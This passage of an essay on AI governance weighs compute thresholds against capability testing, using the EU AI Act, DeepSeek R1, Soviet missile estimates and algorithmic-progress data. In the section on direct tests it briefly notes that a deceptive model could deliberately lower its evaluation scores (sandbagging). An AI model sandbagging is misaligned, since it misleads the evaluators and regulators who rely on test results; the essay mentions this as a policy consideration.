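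In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported exceeding 10^25 FLOP, Inflection AI's Inflection-2. Analysts estimated that GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and a few others had also exceeded it. No developer had reported a model above 10^26 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's 10^25 threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months.

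*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives the most detailed forecast. It predicts with 90% confidence that, by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26. If the threshold instead moved with the industry, capturing only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year.

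A moving compute threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, and Heim and Koessler mention it as an option. But it would create legal uncertainty, because whether a developer's model fell under the rule would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor may not have disclosed.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will soon apply to the wrong models. She points out that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024 with 8 billion parameters, did better on standard benchmarks than Falcon 180B, released a year earlier with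 180 billion.

The example is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on only 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth of its compute. That is still a large change in under a year, and it supports Hooker's point about speed.

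Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises real problems but misjudges what thresholds are for. A filter only has to put nearly all the dangerous models on the side that gets tested, which it can do without ranking models correctly. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and five are dangerous. Twenty models are above the compute threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. If the tests work, testing those 20 finds four dangerous models. Testing the other 980 would cost about 49 times as much and find one more. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much harm the fifth model could do.

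Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (autumn 2024) also argues mainly from the cost of testing everything. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had recently questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computations rather than a system's actual risks. The article replies that measuring actual risks means running expensive evaluations on every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups couldn't. It proposes setting a compute threshold between GPT-4's level and the level expected for GPT-5, testing every model above it, and raising it if the tests find nothing dangerous.

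This plan assumes that new dangers appear first in the models with the most training compute. That was true of language models up to 2024, but it has been less reliable since. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model OpenAI had released earlier that year. The article anticipated some of this and suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model.

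Heim and Koessler expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, giving regulators time to adjust. Regulators still have to make that adjustment, however. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and Recital 111 calls for supplementing it with benchmarks. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, and the consolidated text of July 2026 keeps the threshold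 at 10^25.

Setting a compute threshold is difficult partly because nobody agrees whether it should rise or fall over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. A regulator who wanted to keep covering models with that ability would have to lower the threshold almost to the level at which a model counts as general-purpose. A regulator who wanted to follow the frontier, with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, would raise it to about 9 × 10^26, more than 2,000 times the lower threshold.

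The higher threshold would catch new abilities when they first appear, and the lower one would follow known dangers as they spread to cheaper models. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* explicitly covers only the first appearance of danger. A single threshold can't do both for long. Using a high compute threshold for new dangers and some other rule for the spread of old ones seems more promising, and the Commission could do roughly that if it used its power to designate smaller models.

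### A model caught without need, and one missed

Inflection-2 is a fair example of a model that a compute threshold captures unnecessarily. It powered a friendly chatbot and scored below GPT-4 on most standard tests in its developer's own results. Even the Transformer article defending thresholds accepts that models like GPT-4 could not design bioweapons and gave would-be attackers little more help than a web search. On that assessment, a weaker model trained with similar compute posed no large-scale danger. Inflection-2 came out before the European duties applied, so crossing the threshold put no burden on its developer. Under today's rules, a developer in the same position would have to notify the Commission and then either convince it that the model should be exempt or carry out the evaluations.

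That is a tolerable error, and one that regulators can only recognise with hindsight. GPT-4-level models looked harmless because people had tested them.

The more serious kind of error is a miss. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and reported results close to those of OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest systems available, on mathematics and programming. R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

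6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added only a small fraction of that compute. OpenAI had rated o1 as a medium risk for helping people with chemical and biological weapons, so a filter should have sent R1, which had similar reasoning ability, for testing.

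High scores in mathematics do not make a model dangerous, and the Commission could in principle have designated R1 later. But DeepSeek published the model's parameters for anyone to download, so by then thousands of people would have had copies that no regulator could recall. For models released this way, the power to designate a model below the compute threshold is a much weaker safeguard than the filter above it.

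This case shows that misses can occur close to the frontier, where the defenders of thresholds thought them least likely, but one case isn't enough to establish how often they happen.

### What direct tests add, and what they can't reach

Evaluators want to test for dangerous capabilities directly because a test can show which ones a model has. The test can also include the tools and extra training that an attacker might use. Heim and Koessler agree that capability is a better guide to risk than compute. They also agree that evaluators should test the enhanced version of a model, since that is the version developers will release.

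Tests are hard to carry out well. An evaluator may miss an ability because of a badly worded prompt, as small changes in wording can produce large differences in results. A company can choose favourable tests, and either the company or a deceptive model could deliberately lower the model's scores, which researchers call sandbagging. Outside authorities need much more access to check a test result than to check a compute figure, and Heim and Koessler doubted in 2024 that regulators had the expertise.

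Some advocates of strict controls give compute a larger role. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that governments be able to halt training runs above a set size. They argue that tests for known dangers can't reveal unknown ones, so compute should be the trigger and tests should only help to adjust it. The limit would fall when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. This position is consistent, but it turns compute from a filter into something close to a verdict. Heim and Koessler accept compute as a crude measure for a rule that requires notification, but that crudeness is much harder to accept in a rule that forbids training.

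Tests are also limited because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, however good the methods become. Evaluators can test partly trained versions during a run, and they can test earlier models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did with programming problems before it finished GPT-4. Extrapolation still requires an estimate of how much compute the new model will use and how its developer will train it, so a forecaster looking two years ahead needs those estimates as well as today's test results.

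### When developers test again

Some developers have used compute to decide when to test their models again. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, required them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 Frontier Safety Framework aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to retest after three months of other improvements, because fine-tuning can change what a model does with little extra compute.

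Crox found that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, it doubles in about three and a half months, quadruples in seven, and grows sixfold in nine. The three companies' rules therefore allowed quite different intervals between tests, and nobody had evidence that dangerous abilities would appear slowly enough for tests about nine months apart to catch them in time.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute suits this internal purpose better than it suits law. A company can measure how much its methods have improved, but researchers haven't agreed on which performance measure to use, and outsiders would need confidential information to check the result.

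OpenAI has since moved away from a fixed multiple. Its revised framework of April 2025 calls for testing every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff will use them. Anthropic's revision of October 2024, later superseded, kept the fourfold rule but allowed six months of other improvements instead of three. Under OpenAI's newer rule, a clever training method is less likely to let a model avoid testing, but the rule depends more on the company's judgement of what counts as a substantial advance.

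### Regulating the developer instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that rules should apply to companies with certain characteristics, such as annual spending of $1 billion on AI research and development, rather than to individual models. In their view, much of the risk comes from what a company does as a whole, including how well it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. A rule attached to one training run can miss these practices.

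If final training runs are as small a part of research compute as Denain and Wu estimated, a threshold for a single run ignores most of the work that produced the model. The proposal includes that work because it uses total spending. This also keeps a company from escaping the rule by splitting its work among several smaller runs.

The rule would miss a small company with an unusually good method, however capable its model. This is the R1 problem applied to companies instead of models. A developer can also disguise its spending more easily than it might seem if it belongs to a larger group or gets its chips from an investor, and spending is harder to compare across countries.

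California has combined the two approaches, with a compute threshold for the model and a revenue threshold for the heaviest duties. This spares small companies, but it keeps a weakness of the 10^26 threshold: a rich company whose models all used less compute would have no duties under the Act. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version would cover that company. The regulator would still have to decide what to look for, and knowing that a company spends a billion dollars on research would be no more useful for that than knowing a model's FLOP count.

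## The case for examining planned uses

The first two positions both rely on plans, through the spending projection behind Whitfill and colleagues' forecast and through a regulator's choice of what to test for. The third position counts plans as evidence from the start, because the same resources could lead to too many different results.

### A set of results and a choice among them

An actor's compute and tools determine which results are possible, and its plan determines which one occurs. Predicting a single result therefore requires knowing the plan as well, unless the actor has no real choice.

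The earlier cluster of 100,000 H100s, for example, could spend 90 days on one run of about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP or on twelve runs about the size of GPT-4's. The number of chips rules out a run of 10^28 FLOP, but it doesn't tell us whether to expect one large run or twelve smaller ones. If R stands for the holdings, p for a plan and f(R, p) for the result, the set of possible results is:

S(R) = {f(R, p) : the holder could carry out p with R}

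Compute and tools alone support a forecast of a single result only if every plan their holder might adopt would lead to nearly the same result. That may be true of a whole industry whose members copy one another, as the case for compute forecasts assumes. A company may also have no choice of plan, for example if it has already sold all its capacity under long contracts. The case for examining planned uses is strongest for a single actor with flexible resources and few commitments.

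A forecaster can also give each plan a probability instead of committing to one, but averaging the results can mislead. If the single large run and the twelve smaller ones are equally likely, the average size of the largest run is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which neither plan would produce. Reporting both possibilities with their probabilities is better, but the forecaster must still judge how likely each plan is.

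The formula leaves out skill. Two teams could follow the same plan on the same chips and get different results because one is more skilled. We can learn little from a team's plan about how well the team will carry it out, so if a team fails for lack of skill, that is not evidence that forecasters should have examined its plan.

### Resources, services and power

Economists and political theorists made similar arguments long before anyone applied them to AI. In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), Edith Penrose distinguished a firm's resources from the services they provide. Only the services are inputs to production, and the same machine or employee can provide different services in different firms. Kor and Mahoney (2004) explain that Penrose thought firms create value by managing resources effectively and inventively, not by merely possessing them.

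Penrose also thought that a firm's resources can provide new services as its managers gain experience with them. If so, what the firm can achieve can grow without it buying anything, and a count of its holdings doesn't fully determine even the limit of what it can achieve. But much of her argument concerns managers' skill and experience, so it supports the case against relying on holdings better than it supports the case for examining plans.

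In *Capital and Its Structure*, the economist Lachmann (1956) examined why firms hold such different combinations of buildings, machines and stocks of goods. His preface to the second edition says that each combination reflects the production plan of the firm's owners and managers, within the limits that technology sets. Firms differ even in fiercely competitive industries because they expect different futures. This is a reason to doubt that competition will make AI developers' plans nearly identical.

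However, if equipment reflects a plan, an observer can infer something about the plan from the equipment. A brewery's vats leave little doubt that its owner plans to make beer. AI chips reveal less, because a developer can use the same chips to run experiments, train models or serve customers.

In *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), the political theorist Peter Morriss warned against what he called the vehicle fallacy, which is mistaking a power for the thing that gives rise to it. Alcohol gives whisky the power to intoxicate, but we can measure the alcohol without knowing how drunk a particular person will get. Similarly, a chip count can be evidence of AI capability, but it is not a measurement of it.

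Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, replies that there is no fallacy if we measure resources relative to what others have, since a fortune buys less influence among billionaires. This relative measure works well for an AI developer's position in the industry. A hundred thousand H100s was a remarkable cluster in 2024, but it was about a seventeenth of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The measure works less well for what a system can do on a fixed task, because a model doesn't get worse at chemistry when a competitor buys more chips. It also doesn't remove the need to consider plans, because Dowding concludes that strategy has to be part of the concept of power itself.

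Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, asks why countries with great resources so often fail to get their way, which he calls the paradox of unrealized power. His preferred explanation is that analysts counted resources without specifying who was trying to get whom to do what, rather than that the countries lacked the skill or will to use what they had. Nuclear weapons, for example, may deter an attack on a country but do nothing to win over people in a distant one. He compares the analyst's task to judging whether an architect has enough materials, which is easier to do well after learning whether the plan is for a birdhouse or a cathedral.

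How far this applies to AI depends on how easily one resource converts into another. Baldwin contrasts money, which buys almost anything, with political resources, which are much harder to convert. Compute is probably more like money than bombers are, because its holder can switch it between many tasks or rent it out. Counting an AI company's chips therefore tells an analyst more than counting a country's bombers, but the analyst still has to ask what the company is building. The analyst can limit that inquiry to a few uses. Baldwin quotes the earlier scholars Harold and Margaret Sprout, who expected analysts to discard remote possibilities and study the few that mattered.

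### What American analysts inferred about Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), the SS-6, and within weeks used the same type of rocket to launch the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. Their first estimates were based on what it could do. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) reports a December 1957 estimate that it could have 500 ICBMs in operation between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The encyclopedia article *Missile gap* quotes an August 1958 estimate that it had the "technical and industrial capability" for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

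By the end of 1959 the analysts had more evidence. The Soviet Union had tested fewer missiles than they expected, which suggested a deliberate programme rather than a crash one. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history for the CIA, explain that the agencies' next projection still relied on production capacity. Its low figures assumed the output of one missile plant and its high figures assumed two. The Air Force dissented with higher figures for the later years. This is how the projected numbers of launchers compare with later estimates of the actual ones:

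| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force's projection | Agencies' projection, February 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The agencies' production estimate was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961, eighteen months ahead, but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, three and a half years ahead. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, but a delay can ruin a short-term forecast and matter much less once production catches up.

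The CIA later concluded that in 1958 the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few SS-6 missiles and concentrate on developing better ones. Parkinson and Potter call ignorance of this plan the major flaw in the February 1960 estimate. The Soviet Union had the necessary skill, since the SS-6 was reliable and later launched Soviet spacecraft.

But the decision probably had a technical cause. The SS-6 was huge, needed elaborate support facilities and used a very cold fuel that couldn't stay in the missile for long. The next missile, the SS-7, was smaller and used a storable fuel. American analysts knew roughly how heavy the SS-6 was but, according to the CIA, saw little sign that it would be hard to deploy in large numbers. If they had understood the missile better, they might have inferred the plan without access to the Kremlin.

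The agencies had also tried to consider Soviet plans. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that estimates now reflected what the Soviet Union intended to do instead of what it could do. Allen Dulles, who ran the CIA, denied that they relied only on intentions. Guessing at intentions lowered the projection for mid-1961 from as many as 500 missiles to at most 200 launchers, which was closer but still far too high.

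Their guesses also differed widely. An estimate from August 1960, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, set out three possible Soviet programmes, which would produce 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963. The Army and Navy chose the lowest figure, Dulles the middle one and the Air Force the highest, but all three were too high. The Air Force expected the most launchers because it thought that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would not settle for deterrence.

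Better observation did much to correct the error. In August 1960 an American satellite returned the first usable satellite photographs of Soviet territory, and later satellites could search for launch sites across far more of the country than spy planes had covered. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for American and British intelligence, reported that the large missile force was a bluff. Parkinson and Potter say that his testimony alone could not settle the matter. That September the agencies estimated that 10 to 25 launchers were in operation. The Air Force still thought there had been about 50 in mid-1961.

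Launchers and factories are both resources, but counting launchers requires much less knowledge of a government's plans, because the government has already made most of the decisions that turn factory capacity into a missile force. In June 1961 the CIA gave a similar reason why bomber estimates were more certain than missile estimates. Analysts had good data on bomber production and bomber units, but for missiles they relied much more on indirect evidence and on ideas about Soviet military thinking.

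### Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme

By the early 1990s, the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo was trying to make biological weapons. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that a catastrophic war was coming. The group failed to make the weapons even though it had plenty of money, members with scientific training, and its own laboratories and equipment.

In 1990 the group tried to spread botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of its building in Tokyo. No confirmed cases of botulism or anthrax followed. In 2001 Paul Keim and colleagues reported that samples from the 1993 release matched a strain used to vaccinate animals, which is far less dangerous than ordinary anthrax. Why the botulinum attack failed is less certain, but the group had trouble producing and spreading biological agents.

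An outsider who counted the group's money, scientists and equipment would probably have overestimated the danger from its biological programme. Learning that the group planned to kill large numbers of people would have made the overestimate worse. The outsider needed to know that the group lacked skill and a dangerous strain. The strain was a resource, but an inventory of laboratories and staff wouldn't have shown that it was missing.

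The group's chemical weapons programme makes the case less one-sided. The group made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed about 20 people with it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The chemical and biological programmes had the same leaders, funds and end use, but only the chemical programme worked. To predict the deaths, an analyst would have had to know that the group also planned to make chemical weapons and that it was more skilled at making them than biological ones, and could not have inferred either fact from its aim of causing mass death.

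The missile case supports the argument for examining plans better than the Aum Shinrikyo case does, because the Soviet Union chose not to build more launchers even though it could have, while Aum tried to make effective biological weapons and failed.

### Preparing for the worst case

Someone responsible for defence may reply that planned uses don't matter to them, because they need to know the most an opponent could do, and resources set that limit. A government can change its intentions overnight, but factories and armies take years to build. A defender who prepares for the limit will therefore be ready if the opponent's plans change.

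Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the missile estimates, gave a version of this defence in a February 1961 note reproduced by the CIA. He wrote that the evidence on missile production and deployment was so weak that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but that they gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not counter. The Army took a similar approach to dates. It believed that at the start of 1960 the Soviet Union could launch only a few missiles in an emergency, but considered it prudent to assume for planning that regular operations had begun.

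The reply is strong when preparation is cheap. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and p is the probability that the opponent acts. The precaution is worth taking on average if:

p > C / L

If C is $2 million and L is $10 billion, p only has to exceed 0.02% to justify spending C, so it makes little sense to spend months studying an opponent's plans before deciding. If C is $5 billion, p has to exceed 50%, and the decision depends heavily on what the opponent is likely to do.

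Anyone who makes this worst-case argument, however, gives up the claim that resources predict what will happen. They should describe 500 missiles as a limit, which is consistent with an actual force of four. Officials and the public may still treat the limit as a forecast. The CIA notes that both defenders and critics of the Eisenhower administration publicly used the estimates to support comparisons with American missile plans.

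Preparing for every limit also means preparing for things that can't all happen at once. An actor with enough chips for one very large training run or for a huge number of automated hacking attempts can't use the same chips for both simultaneously. If each of n uses would take all the chips, a defender who prepares for the maximum of each is preparing for n times the compute the actor has. This is manageable for two or three uses but gets harder as the resource has more possible uses.

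The missile scare itself did harm. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that it helped establish patterns in the nuclear arms race that lasted throughout the Cold War and beyond. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* says that both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations struggled to form policies in response to what they believed was a growing Soviet advantage. Parkinson and Potter trace the loss of a U-2 spy plane in May 1960 directly to the controversy, since its pilot was looking for missile sites. The loss ended U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, leaving analysts with less information when they most wanted it.

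Preparations can also change what the opponent does, so a country that builds for the worst case may give its rival a reason to bring it about. According to the August 1960 estimate, later Soviet missile plans would depend substantially on how American forces developed.

The argument that intentions can change suddenly is more persuasive for AI than it was for missiles. Soviet leaders could change their minds in a day, but they still had to build launch sites, and they didn't reach 91 launchers until mid-1963. A developer can often move chips from customers to training much faster, or let another company use them, as the lease of xAI's Colossus 1 cluster shows. Even a correct forecast of how compute will be used can therefore go out of date quickly. But a developer that changes its plans still needs time to train a model, so the worst case for the next week is much milder than for the next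 year.

### Lacking a resource and having one

If a capability requires a resource, an actor without the resource doesn't have the capability, but an actor with the resource may still lack the capability. The absence of a necessary resource is therefore much stronger evidence about capability than its presence.

Suppose ten of 100 suspected groups have a dangerous capability. All ten own a piece of equipment that the capability requires, and so do 45 of the other 90. Learning that a group owns the equipment raises the probability that it has the capability from 10% to about 18%, because ten of the 55 owners do. If a group doesn't own the equipment, the probability falls to zero.

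Owning a resource is stronger evidence of danger when few harmless groups have it. Suppose ten of 100 groups are dangerous and all ten own a piece of equipment. If only five of the other 90 own it, ten of the 15 owners are dangerous, or about 67%. Specialised resources such as a missile launcher or a virulent strain are stronger evidence than general ones such as money or laboratory space. A large stock of AI chips is rare, but nearly all its owners have ordinary commercial uses for it, so having one is weak evidence that the owner is developing a dangerous system.

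Observers also have to be able to establish that a resource is missing. In 1960 American analysts examined about 95 possible Soviet launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. The Army argued that evidence like this deserved more weight and that dismissing it led to overestimates. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who should have been hard to hide. But spy planes hadn't covered large parts of the country. The agencies decided that failing to find launchers didn't show there were none, a conclusion that was reasonable for a handful of missiles but much less so for hundreds.

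A group's lack of equipment is weaker evidence that it isn't dangerous when the group could use a substitute. In the example with 100 groups, suppose that three of the ten dangerous ones use something else instead. Now three of the 48 groups without the equipment are dangerous, so learning that a group lacks it lowers the probability from 10% to about 6%. The Soviet Union had such a substitute in 1960. The Army thought the Soviets could probably launch a few missiles at North America from their research facilities even if they had no operational sites. Aum Shinrikyo's lack of a dangerous strain kept it from killing people with biological weapons, but it still killed people with a chemical one.

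A group without a large cluster can't train a leading AI model from scratch by current methods, but it can use someone else's training run as a substitute. It can download a model such as DeepSeek's R1, rent chips to run it, or train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train a new model. A lack of chips is therefore good evidence that a group won't produce the next frontier model soon, but much weaker evidence about what it could do with someone else's model.

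## How closely training compute fixes what a model can do

Finished models are the fairest test of the compute view because nobody has to guess how much compute the developer will use to train them. If training compute largely determines what a model can do, two models trained with the same amount of compute should have similar abilities.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Models trained with the same compute can differ in what they can do. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as the company's earlier model Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much data. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. Guessing would get 25%, and human experts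 average about 90%.

Chinchilla used no more training compute than Gopher, but it did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. Forecasters in an earlier survey had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, and Chinchilla exceeded that more than a year early.

Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), a slightly different way of dividing text into tokens, and a different mix of the same data. Most of the gain probably came from the new split of compute between model size and data, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the others.

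The corrected scaling formula suggests that a model with Chinchilla's ratio of training tokens to parameters could have matched Gopher's loss with a little under half of Gopher's compute. Matching Chinchilla's loss with only Gopher's 300 billion training tokens would have required a model nearly eight times Gopher's size, and so nearly eight times its compute.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

A newer model can also be better despite using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower compute to post-training. Until about September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Developers then had new methods of training models to reason, which Epoch AI estimates let a model reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

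In its illustration, which uses made-up but plausible costs, GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would match GPT-4.5's performance. OpenAI could then spend more on post-training and surpass GPT-4.5 while still using less compute in total.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and post-training data to do this well, and that it was under competitive pressure not to wait because Anthropic's models were ahead at programming. On this account, OpenAI chose a smaller training run for commercial reasons that nobody could have inferred from its stock of chips.

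The compute figures are uncertain, although Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-4.5 used more training compute than GPT-5. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The comparison also covers only final training runs. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. This example is therefore weaker evidence against predicting capability from a company's total research compute than against predicting it from a single training run.

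Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up much of the total. But there were exceptions besides GPT-5. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most leading models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4, while the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat competitors trained with less compute.

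*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares developers more systematically and finds that techniques particular to each developer change the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of up to 61. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the least efficient developer would need about 2.7 years of growth to make up that difference, compared with the five and a half months that a company loses by wasting half its compute.

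In the same analysis, compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period covered, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Compute therefore explains most of the frontier's advance over the years, but much less of the difference between two models released in the same year.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The same amount of training compute also produces a more capable model as methods improve. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) does much better on MMLU than GPT-3 (2020), although the two took about the same training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Researchers usually express this progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed result falls each year, and their estimates range from about 3 to 60.

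The threefold estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which used more than 200 measurements, from 2012 to 2023, of how well models predicted two standard collections of text. It covers only pre-training, not anything that happens to a model afterwards. Other estimates are similar. The compute needed for a fixed accuracy in recognising images halved about every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year, according to a survey of estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessing about fourfold for language models in 2025.

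The sixfold estimate uses benchmark scores instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by fitting this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference C − D into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and α sets how steeply the score rises. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. Researchers can use the formula to compare models that never took the same test, and so estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same C. The estimate depends heavily on which family of models they use to relate compute to capability, and its uncertainty range runs from a 2-fold to a 50-fold reduction in compute per year.

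The highest figures are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, the analysis draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average.

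The individual lines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, and some pass through only two or three models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic called the spread a sign that the method was unreliable and suspected that two unusually wasteful models had raised the average. Removing both lowered the average from 57 to 44 and left the median at 16. The critic then predicted that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model would fall about thirteenfold within a year. The author's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

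These estimates differ partly because MIRI's analysis measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can reproduce a result with less compute. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because those developers know the result is possible and can train on the leading model's outputs. The later period also includes reasoning training, which the threefold estimate leaves out. Some of the apparent gain may come from developers tuning their models to popular benchmarks.

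The threefold estimate also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which one of its authors, writing for Epoch AI, now calls clearly false. Correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. His current best guess is about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. He finds even this hard to reconcile with the history, because it would mean DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a model with a broadly similar design from less than six years earlier. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the gain.

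The efficiency gained from better algorithms may depend on how much compute a developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and about 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the two curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold, nearly all of it from the transformer and from Chinchilla's ratio of training data to model size. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude.

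If the result holds, forecasters can't treat compute and methods as separate factors and multiply them, because part of what they measure as better methods appears only when compute grows. A group with few chips would also gain less from published methods than the headline rates imply. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were planning large runs, and might have found others if they had been short of compute.

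The choice of rate makes a very large difference to a fixed compute threshold. Take again a capability that required 10^25 FLOP in 2023. This is what three years of steady progress would do to the requirement, and how long 100 H100s at 35% utilisation would take to meet it:

| Yearly reduction | Total after three years | Compute required | Time on 100 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10^25 FLOP | 9 years |
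| 3-fold | 27 | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP | 4 months |
| 6-fold | 216 | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 15 days |
| 16-fold | 4,096 | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 20 hours |
| 60-fold | 216,000 | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP | 22 minutes |

At sixfold progress, the requirement falls below even the European Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose models. The last row is very hard to believe, which is a good reason not to extend a catch-up rate much beyond the two years of data behind it. But even in the second row, a capability that once needed one of the world's largest clusters comes within reach of a modest company. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that control through compute would probably fail altogether if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

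### Changing only the data

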